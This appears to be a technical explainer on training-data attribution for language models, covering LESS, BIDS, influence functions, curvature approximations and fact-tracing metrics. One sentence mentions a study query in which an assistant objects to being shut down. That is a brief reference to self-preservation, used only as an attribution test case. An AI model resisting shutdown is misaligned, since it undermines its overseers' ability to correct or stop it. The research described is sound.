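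On three of the five tasks, LESS's maximum selection rule performed worst of the rules tested. Round-robin selection, which takes the closest remaining candidate for each target example in turn, worked best for small selections. Ivison and colleagues also used round-robin selection, so their LESS scores may be higher than the original rule would have produced.

The advantage over random selection shrank as the number of selected examples, $B$, grew. Nayak and colleagues derive an upper limit on this advantage that includes a term proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each gradient vector. With the 8,192 entries that LESS uses, raising $B$ from 500 to 10,000 reduces this term by only about 0.04%. The formula therefore can't explain the decline they observed unless the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions, which they think is possible. The derivation also assumes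 a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

### Why LESS can select the same thing many times

LESS scores each candidate independently, so ten copies of an example that scores 0.3 have a combined score of 3. But training on the first copy teaches the model much of what the others contain, so each further copy helps less. Selecting the highest-scoring examples still takes all ten copies, leaving less room for different examples.

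Removing exact duplicates from the pool, as Ivison and colleagues did, leaves paraphrases and examples built from the same template. Selecting within clusters can reduce this redundancy. When Xia, Yu and colleagues took the highest-scoring LESS examples from each cluster of OpenHermes, the average rose by 0.9 points with Qwen2 and 0.5 with Llama-3. Both averages were still below that of the worst random draw, so redundancy was at most part of the problem there.

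Nayak and colleagues tested a rule that gives candidates less weight if they have many close neighbours in the pool. It beat round-robin for larger selections from their first pool, but no rule was consistently best on Dolci Instruct. They also found that a developer may lose little by skipping near-copies, because the exact order near the top of the ranking mattered little. When they divided the most similar tenth of the pool into ten finer groups, models trained on each group performed about equally well on the target tasks.

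### When one task crowds out the others

LESS scores are consistently higher for some tasks than for others, which is a further problem for a developer who wants one model for several tasks. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, using UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning, mathematics and programming data. They chose equal numbers of target examples from seven tasks and computed a LESS score for each pair of candidate and target examples.

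They then averaged each target example's scores over the whole pool. The averages were much higher for MMLU than for BBH, although the pool's reasoning problems resemble BBH more closely. They also noted which task each selected example scored highest for. This was most often MMLU, yet the extra data did not improve the model. When they selected 10% of the pool, LESS scored 64.7 on MMLU and random selection scored 64.9.

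Answer length explains some of the imbalance. Across six of the seven tasks, those with shorter answers had higher average scores (a correlation of −0.77), and MMLU's answers were the shortest. LESS uses cosine similarity to remove the effect of gradient magnitude, so Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may also bias the gradient's direction. However, they found no clear relationship between answer length and score within a task.

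Their remedy, BIDS, has two steps. It first puts the scores for all target examples on the same scale. If $A_{ij}$ is candidate $i$'s score for target example $j$, BIDS subtracts the average score for that target example, $\mu_j$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma_j$:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

It then builds the training set one example at a time. At each step it computes the average normalised scores of the set $T$ selected so far, and adds the candidate that exceeds this average by the most on any one target example:

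$$\Delta_i = \max_j \Big( A'_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{k \in T} A'_{kj} \Big).$$

Suppose there are two target examples, a knowledge question and a programming problem. Over the whole pool, scores average 0.08 for the knowledge question (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.010 for the programming problem (standard deviation 0.005).

| Candidate | Knowledge score | Programming score | Normalised scores |
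|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.010 | 3.0 and 0 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.010 | 2.5 and 0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0 and 2.0 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.010 | 1.5 and 0 |

Ranking by the highest raw score gives A, B, D, C, with the only useful programming example last. Normalising moves C above D, but the top two are still knowledge examples. BIDS selects A first. B then adds nothing because it doesn't exceed A on either target. C exceeds A by 2.0 on programming, so BIDS selects C next. This protection against near-copies is temporary, because once A and C are selected, the average for knowledge falls to 1.5 and B becomes the next choice.

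The table shows average scores over the seven tasks.

| Model | Method | 5% of pool | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| | LESS | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| | BIDS without step-by-step selection | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| | BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Random | 40.2 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| | LESS | 41.0 | 41.4 | 41.8 |
| | BIDS without step-by-step selection | 41.0 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
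| | BIDS | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 |

BIDS beat random selection in all six comparisons, though by only 0.4 points in one. The examples it selected had lower average influence scores on most tasks than those selected without its two steps, but they produced better models. This is direct evidence that adding up the scores of individual examples does not predict the value of a set.

Hidden-state methods have the same problem. In Dai and colleagues' tests, an older version of RDS+ favoured programming examples and scored lower on average than random selection. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ scores were consistently higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval. When they selected 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, picking examples for each task in turn gave an average result of 50.9, compared with 47.9 when they ranked examples by their average score across tasks.

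### Counting the computation used for scoring

Comparing methods at the same number of selected examples ignores the computation spent on choosing them. Ivison and colleagues estimate this from the number of model passes. Processing a token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations for a model with $N$ parameters, and training on it takes about $6N$. For LESS, they count a gradient for every candidate at three checkpoints. If $P$ is the size of the pool and $D$ the number of selected examples, and training lasts two epochs, then

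$$\frac{\text{LESS scoring}}{\text{training}} = \frac{3 \times 6NP}{2 \times 6ND} = \frac{1.5\,P}{D}.$$

The table applies their formulas to a selection of 10,000 examples, with one training run on 10,000 examples as the unit.

| Method | Total for a pool of 200,000 | Total for a pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1 | 1 |
| RDS+ | 8 | 195 |
| LESS | 31 | 874 |
| Training on the whole pool | 20 | 582 |

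By this estimate, scoring a pool with LESS takes 1.5 times as much computation as training on all of it, no matter how few examples the developer selects. The estimate leaves out LESS's warm-up. The original paper's timings were more favourable to LESS, partly because its training runs lasted four epochs instead of two.

At equal total computation, a model trained on data selected by LESS therefore has to beat one trained on far more random data. Even RDS+ rarely beats random selection in this comparison when the selection is small. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ improved results enough to justify its extra computation only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more.

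### The case for LESS

A developer needs to compute the gradients for LESS only once per pool. Spread over seven target tasks, the scoring in the table is equivalent to about 4 training runs per task instead of 30. This helps an organisation that often builds specialised models from the same pool, but it does not favour LESS over RDS+, because a developer can store and reuse hidden states in the same way.

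Scoring examples with a smaller model saves more computation. Nayak and colleagues selected data for Llama-2-7B using the gradients of two SmolLM models with 135 million parameters each. The selections matched or beat random selection on all five tasks, and sometimes beat those made with Llama-2-7B's own gradients. A model of this size has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, so using it to score 200,000 examples would take less computation than training Llama-2-7B once on 10,000. However, it is hard to know which small model to use, since Pythia-160M did no better than random selection on several tasks.

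LESS also suits narrow targets and small selections better than the broad tests suggest. The clearest case is TydiQA, where LESS beat random selection and RDS+ by about 5 points in Ivison and colleagues' test, using only nine target examples. It also scored highest on TydiQA with both of Nayak and colleagues' pools. A developer who has a few examples of a specialised task and a large mixed pool, but can train on only a few thousand examples, has good reason to try LESS, preferably with round-robin selection and several random samples for comparison.

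Matlin and colleagues argue that pretraining researchers should compare attribution with cheaper selection methods at equal total cost, including indexing, scoring and trial runs. Researchers testing the cheaper methods would spend the rest of the budget on more training data or on trying different mixtures. This stricter standard applies equally well to instruction tuning.

They also want attribution to produce something more lasting than a ranking, which applies only to the run it was computed for. They propose that researchers use attribution to find a property that makes data useful, turn it into a selection rule that takes little compute, and test the rule on new data without computing more gradients. They would be wrong if such rules did not beat simple classifiers or selection by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. They report no experiments of their own.

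Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in LESS's selections for MMLU as in the pool it selected from. A fair test of LESS on MMLU should therefore include a baseline that filters for single-letter answers, since this takes almost no computation.

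## How influence functions differ from plain gradient comparison

TracIn and LESS compare a training gradient with a query gradient directly. Influence functions first multiply one of the gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the training loss curves. The method comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and researchers began applying it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

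### The influence function formula

Suppose a model has trained on $N$ examples until their average loss can fall no further. The gradients of the examples then cancel, and their average is zero. If we remove one example, $z$, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and further training moves the parameters until they do. Near the minimum, a small move $\Delta\theta$ changes the average gradient by $H \Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The move that restores the balance therefore satisfies

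$$H \Delta\theta = \frac{1}{N} \nabla L(z, \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta\theta = \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

The dot product of this move with the query's gradient gives the approximate change in the query's loss:

$$L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla L(q, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

The left side is the leave-one-out effect. On the right, $\nabla L(z)$ is the push that disappears with the example, $H^{-1}$ converts the missing push into a movement of the parameters, and $\nabla L(q)$ converts that movement into a change in the query's loss. A positive score marks a proponent, as in TracIn. (Many papers put a minus sign in front because they estimate the effect of adding an example, which under this approximation is equal and opposite.)

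If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, the inverse disappears and leaves $\nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z)$. Up to a constant factor, this is both GradSim, which is the gradient dot product at one checkpoint, and a single term of TracInCP's sum.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 1). The Hessian is diagonal, with curvature 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, so its inverse multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.1 and the second by 2. The table omits the factor $1/N$, which is the same for every example.

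| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |

The dot product ranks A first, while the influence function ranks B first. The cosine scores them equally, so correcting for curvature is not the same as scaling gradients to unit length. A has the larger gradient, but it acts on a parameter where even a small change would raise the average loss on the rest of the training data a lot, so removing A barely shifts that parameter. Removing B shifts its parameter further because the average loss is much less sensitive to it.

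In a language model, a change along a high-curvature direction alters many predictions at once. The correction gives such directions less weight. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

Researchers add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to every curvature before inverting. Without it, a direction with almost no curvature would get an almost unlimited score. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the example, that would be 0.525, giving A a score of 0.29 and B a score of 0.98. A ranks first again when $\lambda$ is above 4.25, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the scores are nearly proportional to the plain dot products. An influence function with heavy damping is therefore close to GradSim, whatever estimate of the Hessian it uses.

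### Approximating the Hessian

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert.

Most implementations first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as a linear function of the parameters. $G$ has no negative curvatures, so with damping it always has an inverse. For a language model, $G$ also equals an average of products of gradient entries if the next words used to compute those gradients are sampled from the model's predictions. Implementations can therefore estimate $G$ from gradients alone.

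Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in slides on TrackStar, describe TracIn, TRAK, LESS, LoGra and EK-FAC as normalized gradient dot products. The methods differ mainly in the matrix they place between the gradients. The table shows how many numbers each estimate of that matrix needs for one layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 16.8 million weights.

| Curvature estimate | What it keeps | Numbers stored |
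|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 0 |
| Diagonal | One curvature per weight | 16.8 million |
| Autocorrelation of gradients projected to 8,192 entries | All pairs of projected entries | 67 million |
| K-FAC | Pairs of inputs and pairs of outputs | 34 million |
| EK-FAC | The same, with remeasured curvatures | 50 million |
| Full Gauss-Newton matrix for the layer | All pairs of weights | 281 trillion |

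The diagonal correction takes the least computation, because Adam already keeps a running average of squared gradients, $v$, which is a rough estimate of the diagonal of $G$. LESS divides each candidate's update by $\sqrt{v}$, which is only part of the correction an influence function would make. In the two-parameter example, dividing by the square roots of the curvatures gives scores of 0.95 for A and 1.41 for B, so the order still flips but the gap is smaller. A diagonal estimate also leaves out every interaction between parameters.

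TRAK, a method from 2023, and TrackStar recover some of those interactions. They compress the gradients by random projection, then compute how each pair of entries in the short vectors varies together across the training examples. If $\phi(z)$ is the projected gradient of example $z$, the matrix and the basic score are

$$R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(z_i)\, \phi(z_i)^{\top}, \qquad \text{score}(z, q) = \phi(q)^{\top} R^{-1} \phi(z).$$

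$R$ is the autocorrelation matrix of the gradients. Multiplying by its inverse is called whitening, the term *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) uses for TRAK's correction. Whitening reduces the weight of directions that many training gradients share. The extra computation is modest because $R$ can be calculated from the projected gradients already in the index.

Both shortcuts use gradients for the words that occur in the training text rather than words drawn from the model's predictions. Grosse and colleagues note that the resulting matrix has less favourable properties than $G$. They also suspect that projection and curvature correction work against each other. Whitening makes most directions about equally important, so a short projection may discard directions that matter.

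K-FAC avoids projection by exploiting the structure of a layer. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two much shorter vectors: the layer's inputs, $a$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, $s$. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and assumes that $a$ and $s$ vary independently, so it can average them separately:

$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}],$$

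where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. To invert the large matrix, the software only has to invert the two small ones.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a weight has $a^2 = 4$ and $s^2 = 4$ on half of the tokens, and both are zero on the other half. Its true curvature is the average of $a^2 s^2$, which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the two averages, 2 and 2, and gets 4. Without damping, that error would double the weight's contribution to the score. K-FAC would make the same kind of error for a weight that responds only to a rare feature and gets a large gradient only when that feature is present.

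EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but measures the curvature along each of them from the data. In this example, it would give the correct value of 8. It cannot correct the directions, so it still misses interactions that K-FAC's structure leaves out.

An older alternative, LiSSA, approximates the product of the inverse and the query's gradient through repeated small corrections. It often needs thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as long as computing a gradient. EK-FAC does most of its computation once and reuses the result for every query. Grosse and colleagues found that the two were about equally accurate, but EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. They still applied it only to the model's multilayer perceptron layers, not to attention, and had to split K-FAC's matrices into smaller blocks for the largest model.

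With EK-FAC, the curvature correction no longer takes up most of the computation. In the EK-FAC experiments, most of the computation went into the gradients of candidate training texts, which a plain dot product also needs.

Storing those gradients is a separate problem, which LoGra and *LoRIF* (2026) reduce by using the same layer structure as K-FAC. LoGra compresses the input and output vectors before multiplying them, which avoids building the full gradient. If it shortens both from 4,096 entries to 64, a layer's gradient shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 4,096. *LoRIF* goes further by storing each compressed gradient as a few pairs of short vectors, with each pair of 64-entry vectors taking 128 numbers. It also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix.

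### Dividing up a run or removing an example

TracIn divides the drop in loss during one training run among the training examples, while an influence function estimates the effect of removing one. The two methods would therefore disagree even if the Hessian were exact, and their answers can be far apart when the training set contains identical copies of an example.

Consider a model with a single parameter, $\theta$, that starts at 0. Fifty identical training examples each have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and a fifty-first has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0. The query is identical to the first fifty. Training ends at $\theta = 50/51$, or about 0.98.

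| Quantity | Change in the query's loss |
|---|---|
| Fall over the whole run | 0.4998 |
| TracIn's credit for each copy | about 0.01 |
| Rise after removing one copy and retraining | 0.0000078 |
| Influence function's estimate for one copy | 0.0000075 |
| Rise after removing all fifty copies and retraining | 0.4998 |

The influence function estimates the effect of removing one copy almost exactly, and its estimate is more than a thousand times smaller than TracIn's credit. Its fifty estimates add up to 0.0004, far below the effect of removing all the copies. Garima and colleagues raise this problem with near-copies as an objection to the removal test. The objection doesn't show that TracIn predicts removal better, and TracIn's prediction would be far off in this example.

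Their second objection is that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum, where the average gradient is zero, but developers rarely train modern networks that far. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative curvatures. If the second curvature in the earlier example were −0.5 instead of 0.5, B's score would change from 2 to −2, turning a strong proponent into a strong opponent. TracIn doesn't require convergence, only training steps small enough for the straight-line approximation to be accurate.

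The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping prevent these reversals, but they also change what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts.

| Source of the mismatch | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm start | The formula describes changes near the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch can reach a different solution |
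| Proximity | Damping penalises movement away from the current parameters |
| Non-convergence | Retraining can continue learning that the original run left unfinished |
| Linearization | The formula extrapolates along a straight line |
| Solver | The software only approximates the inverse |

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" splits the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts, and measures each on tasks ranging from simple regression to small language models. For logistic regression, which has a single minimum, all five were small. For neural networks, three parts accounted for most of the mismatch: starting from the trained weights instead of from scratch, adding a damping term that keeps the weights near their trained values, and stopping training before it converges. The other two, the error from linear approximation and the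 error from solving the resulting equations inexactly, were usually at least ten times smaller. A better solver would therefore do little to make the estimates match retraining.

Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula is a good estimate of something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters, $\theta^s$, whether or not training has converged, and finds the parameters that minimise

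$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, with $D_i$ measuring the change on example $i$. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The PBRF therefore describes how a trained model changes when we raise its loss on $z$ while disturbing everything else as little as possible. The influence function with $G$ and damping is the linear approximation to that change.

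On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with all three kinds of ground truth for five networks. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from the trained parameters, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the PBRF. Each comparison used only 20 removed examples, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the gap between the PBRF and both kinds of retraining is too large to dismiss. The order of the examples matters more for attribution, and agreement on it was less consistent. The rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.99 for two networks but 0.52 for another.

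Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. However, it poorly predicts the effect of deleting a document and retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues also expect it to miss changes in which several parts of a network develop together, because it covers only small adjustments to a finished model. TracInCP does include earlier stages of training, and methods that need more computation cover the whole run.

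### Evidence that curvature helps

Grosse and colleagues tested how closely EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain dot product matched the PBRF, using 500 training examples at a time. The two curvature methods, EK-FAC and LiSSA, correlated more strongly with the PBRF than the dot product did, both on small regression and image tasks and on a language model with 810 million parameters.

This result follows partly from the test's design. The PBRF penalises changes to the model's other predictions, and this penalty produces the curvature term in the formula, so a method without that term is bound to be at a disadvantage. The test shows that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is the right target for tracing an output to its sources.

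The second comparison, which did not depend on the PBRF, used both methods to search 100,000 pretraining passages for the sources of the language model's outputs. In one query, the prompt was "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion was "the Consumer Price Index". EK-FAC's top passage was about Social Security payments and mentioned that index, while the dot product's was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. Keywords from the query appeared in 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages and 10 of the dot product's. For a query in which an assistant objects to being shut down, the dot product's top passage was a transcript of a craft tutorial. EK-FAC's was about Spartan warriors and shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, but little else.

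Grosse and colleagues gave details for only these two queries, and shared keywords do not prove influence. The comparison also had no cosine baseline. Scaling the gradients to unit length, as cosine similarity does, might have removed many of the irrelevant passages without any curvature correction.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, checked influence scores against retraining. They trained small networks on 1,617 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the ranking of the retrained models' results. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix generally did best, followed by a version without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

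The table shows how much each approximation contributed to the total accuracy lost in going from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network.

| Approximation | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| No interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | −2% | 30% | 9% |
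| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, the standard first step of replacing the Hessian with $G$ caused most of the drop in performance. This is a concern for language models because developers often stop training them well before convergence. Late in training, the methods performed more alike, so the percentages in the last column are shares of a smaller drop.

This is better evidence for curvature than agreement with the PBRF is, because the ground truth came from retraining. However, Hong and colleagues compared estimates of curvature only with each other, not with the plain dot product. They also used no damping, unlike most work on large models, and they caution that the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger networks.

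### Evidence that it makes little difference

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the plain dot product of gradients alongside two curvature methods, LiSSA and DataInf (a faster approximation designed for LoRA), and a method that compares the models' hidden states and uses no gradients. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models with LoRA on tasks with known categories, such as ten ways of transforming a sentence. For each query, they checked whether the top-ranked training example came from the same category.

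| Model | Method | Emotions | Sentence transformations | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Dot product | 26.7% | 14.0% | 98.0% |
| | LiSSA | 27.2% | 15.0% | 98.0% |
| | DataInf | 33.2% | 39.0% | 99.0% |
| | Hidden states | 88.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Dot product | 43.8% | 54.0% | 94.0% |
| | LiSSA | 43.7% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| | DataInf | 35.5% | 32.0% | 96.0% |
| | Hidden states | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |

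LiSSA stayed within a point of the dot product. DataInf differed from the dot product, but not in a consistent direction. On sentence transformations, it was 25 points better with Llama and 22 points worse with Mistral. Li and colleagues also tested the methods on finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data. For a query about insider trading, LiSSA and the dot product both ranked the same harmless explanation of linear regression first. These two methods differed most when a quarter of the data was harmful, where LiSSA scored 40.8% with Llama and the dot product scored 29.2%.

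Li and colleagues attribute the similarity to damping. They argue that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has few directions with any curvature. In all the others only the damping remains, so the inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This is plausible but incomplete, because flat directions don't matter if the gradients don't point along them. Under the Gauss-Newton approximation, training gradients lie entirely in directions with some curvature. The correction disappears only if the damping is large compared with the curvature in those directions, as in the two-parameter example with $\lambda$ above 4.25.

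They also argue that influence functions measure the wrong thing, because changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by about 91 with the harmful data. This argument is weak, because influence functions multiply the parameters' movement by the query's gradient, so two moves of equal length in different directions can have very different scores.

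The poor results for gradient methods in these tests also don't show that they misjudge the effect of removing training examples, because the answer key assumes that examples in the query's category influenced it most, and hidden states may just be better at recognising categories. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that scores from gradient-based methods correlated more strongly with one another than with scores from methods that compare a model's internal vectors. It suggests that the two groups measure different kinds of influence, so a developer who switches from gradients to hidden states may be changing what the scores measure.

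The results for and against using curvature are compatible. Hong and colleagues used nearly exact curvature without damping on tiny networks, where the correction had the best chance of helping. Li and colleagues used rough approximations on large models, where LiSSA had almost no effect on the ranking. A developer can test which case applies by computing scores with and without the correction for a sample of queries. If the rankings are nearly the same, the correction isn't worth the extra computation.

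Even if influence functions rank training examples differently from plain gradient comparison, their ranking may not be useful. The forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to change a model's behaviour by removing training documents chosen with several attribution methods, including EK-FAC. For most behaviours, none of the methods did better than removing documents at random. One target was the model's habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the documents did not make the habit less common.

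## Precision at top-k: how often the highest-ranked examples are right

A developer who traces an output reads only the top of the ranking, perhaps ten examples out of millions. Precision at k is the fraction of the top k examples that are relevant to the query. Computing it requires labels that mark which training examples are relevant, and the results depend heavily on how researchers assign those labels.

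### Precision, recall and reciprocal rank

Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked examples that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all relevant examples that appear among those k. If the top k contain $r_k$ relevant examples and the training set contains $R$ of them,

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{r_k}{k}, \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{r_k}{R}.$$

Suppose 20 of 10,000 training examples are relevant, and a method puts 6 of them in its top 10. Precision at 10 is 6/10 = 0.6, and recall at 10 is 6/20 = 0.3. On average, a random ranking would have a precision at 10 of 20/10,000 = 0.002, so the method's precision is 300 times as high as chance.

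The top k can contain at most min(k, R) relevant examples, so precision cannot exceed min(k, R)/k and recall cannot exceed min(k, R)/R. The table extends the example to other values of k.

| k | Relevant examples found | Precision | Highest possible precision | Recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
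| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A precision score means little without the number of relevant examples and the size of the pool. If 20 examples are relevant, the highest possible precision at k = 100 is 0.2, so a score of 0.15 is three quarters of the maximum. If only three are relevant, even a perfect method would have a precision of 0.3 at k = 10.

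Mean reciprocal rank, described in the first section, averages 1/rank of the first relevant example, so it ignores everything below that example. A ranking with one relevant example at the top and none in the next thousand scores 1, the same as a perfect ranking. The measure is also most sensitive to changes near the top. Moving the first relevant example from second place to first adds 0.5 to a query's score, while moving it from tenth to fifth adds 0.1.

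### Fact tracing in 2022

Fact tracing was hard to test on a language model because nobody knew which pretraining sentences had taught the model a given fact. Akyürek and colleagues got around this by teaching a model new facts. They took Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, a dataset that labels each sentence with the facts it states, and blanked out a name in each. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters, to fill in the blanks. The main test used only queries that the model had answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. They counted a training sentence as relevant to a query if it stated the query's fact.

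This key leaves out indirect sources. A model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, but the key would mark that sentence as irrelevant.

Scoring all 1.56 million training examples for every query would have taken too much computation, so Akyürek and colleagues scored a subset for each query: all the relevant examples, BM25's top 100, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. BM25's results are the same as in a full search, while the other methods could only do worse on the full set, so any method that loses to BM25 here would also lose in a full search.

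Their version of TracIn summed scores over three checkpoints without weighting them by learning rate. At each checkpoint, it rescaled the gradients using the running averages kept by Adafactor, an optimizer similar to Adam, then took their cosine similarity instead of their dot product. They also tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, which for TracIn was the word-embedding layer alone.

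| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| Hidden states after fine-tuning | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.560 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.624 | 0.575 |

Without any tuning, BM25 beat TracIn by a large margin in mean reciprocal rank but by only a few points in recall. TracIn therefore found nearly as many of the relevant sentences, but it more often ranked an irrelevant one first.

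TracIn did better with checkpoints from before fine-tuning than with those from the run that taught the model the facts. Akyürek and colleagues suspect saturation, meaning that once a model knows a fact, the gradients on sentences that state it shrink and carry little information. But checkpoints saved before fine-tuning contain no record of which fine-tuning sentences taught the model anything, so their good score suggests that the test partly measures similarity between texts rather than influence.

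A second dataset had most of the shared wording removed. It contained random facts about 5,000 invented entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and the relations between them were paraphrased. At k = 10, precision was 0.995 for TracIn, 0.971 for hidden states and 0.520 for BM25. TracIn's recall at 10 was 0.08, because each query had far more than ten relevant examples. Gradients can therefore identify the source of a fact almost perfectly when the fact is new to the model and a word search can't rely on shared phrasing. But this test also used the small candidate sets, which can only raise TracIn's score.

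### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Testing a method on a small set of candidates can hide how poorly it does on a large one. Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, a gradient method from 2023, with about 300 wrong candidates per query and got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. When they searched all 19.6 million sentences of their Wikipedia collection, the score fell to 0.001. They attribute most of the drop to TRAK's choice of gradients and its lack of unit-length scaling.

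Their own method, TrackStar, was built for full searches. In the search of all 160 billion tokens of C4 described in the first section, BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while the passages TrackStar chose had more effect on the model. The tail-patch score measures that effect as the change in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage. The Wikipedia search produced the same pattern and also shows how much each part of TrackStar contributes.

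| Score | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Dot product | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Cosine | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Cosine with optimizer correction | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Cosine with optimizer and curvature corrections | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Precision at k would have been a poor measure here because each fact had only 2.5 relevant sentences on average. Even for a perfect ranking, precision at k = 10 would have averaged at most 0.25. Chang and colleagues instead report "recall at 10", which they define as the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten. The invented ranking above has a recall of 0.3 under the usual definition but would score 1 under theirs.

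Scaling the gradients to unit length made the largest difference. In the search of the full pretraining corpus, the dot product had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.003, compared with 0.252 for cosine similarity and 0.338 for TrackStar. Without the scaling, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

The tail-patch scores are more surprising. In the full corpus, the dot product raised the answer's probability by only 0.04%, compared with 0.83% for BM25, 1.95% for the cosine and 2.11% for TrackStar. The dot product should have done best, because it estimates the effect of a training step, which is what the test measures. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise. Their result also partly answers the objection that the tail-patch test favors gradient methods, since the dot product, a plain gradient comparison, did far worse than BM25, a word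 search.

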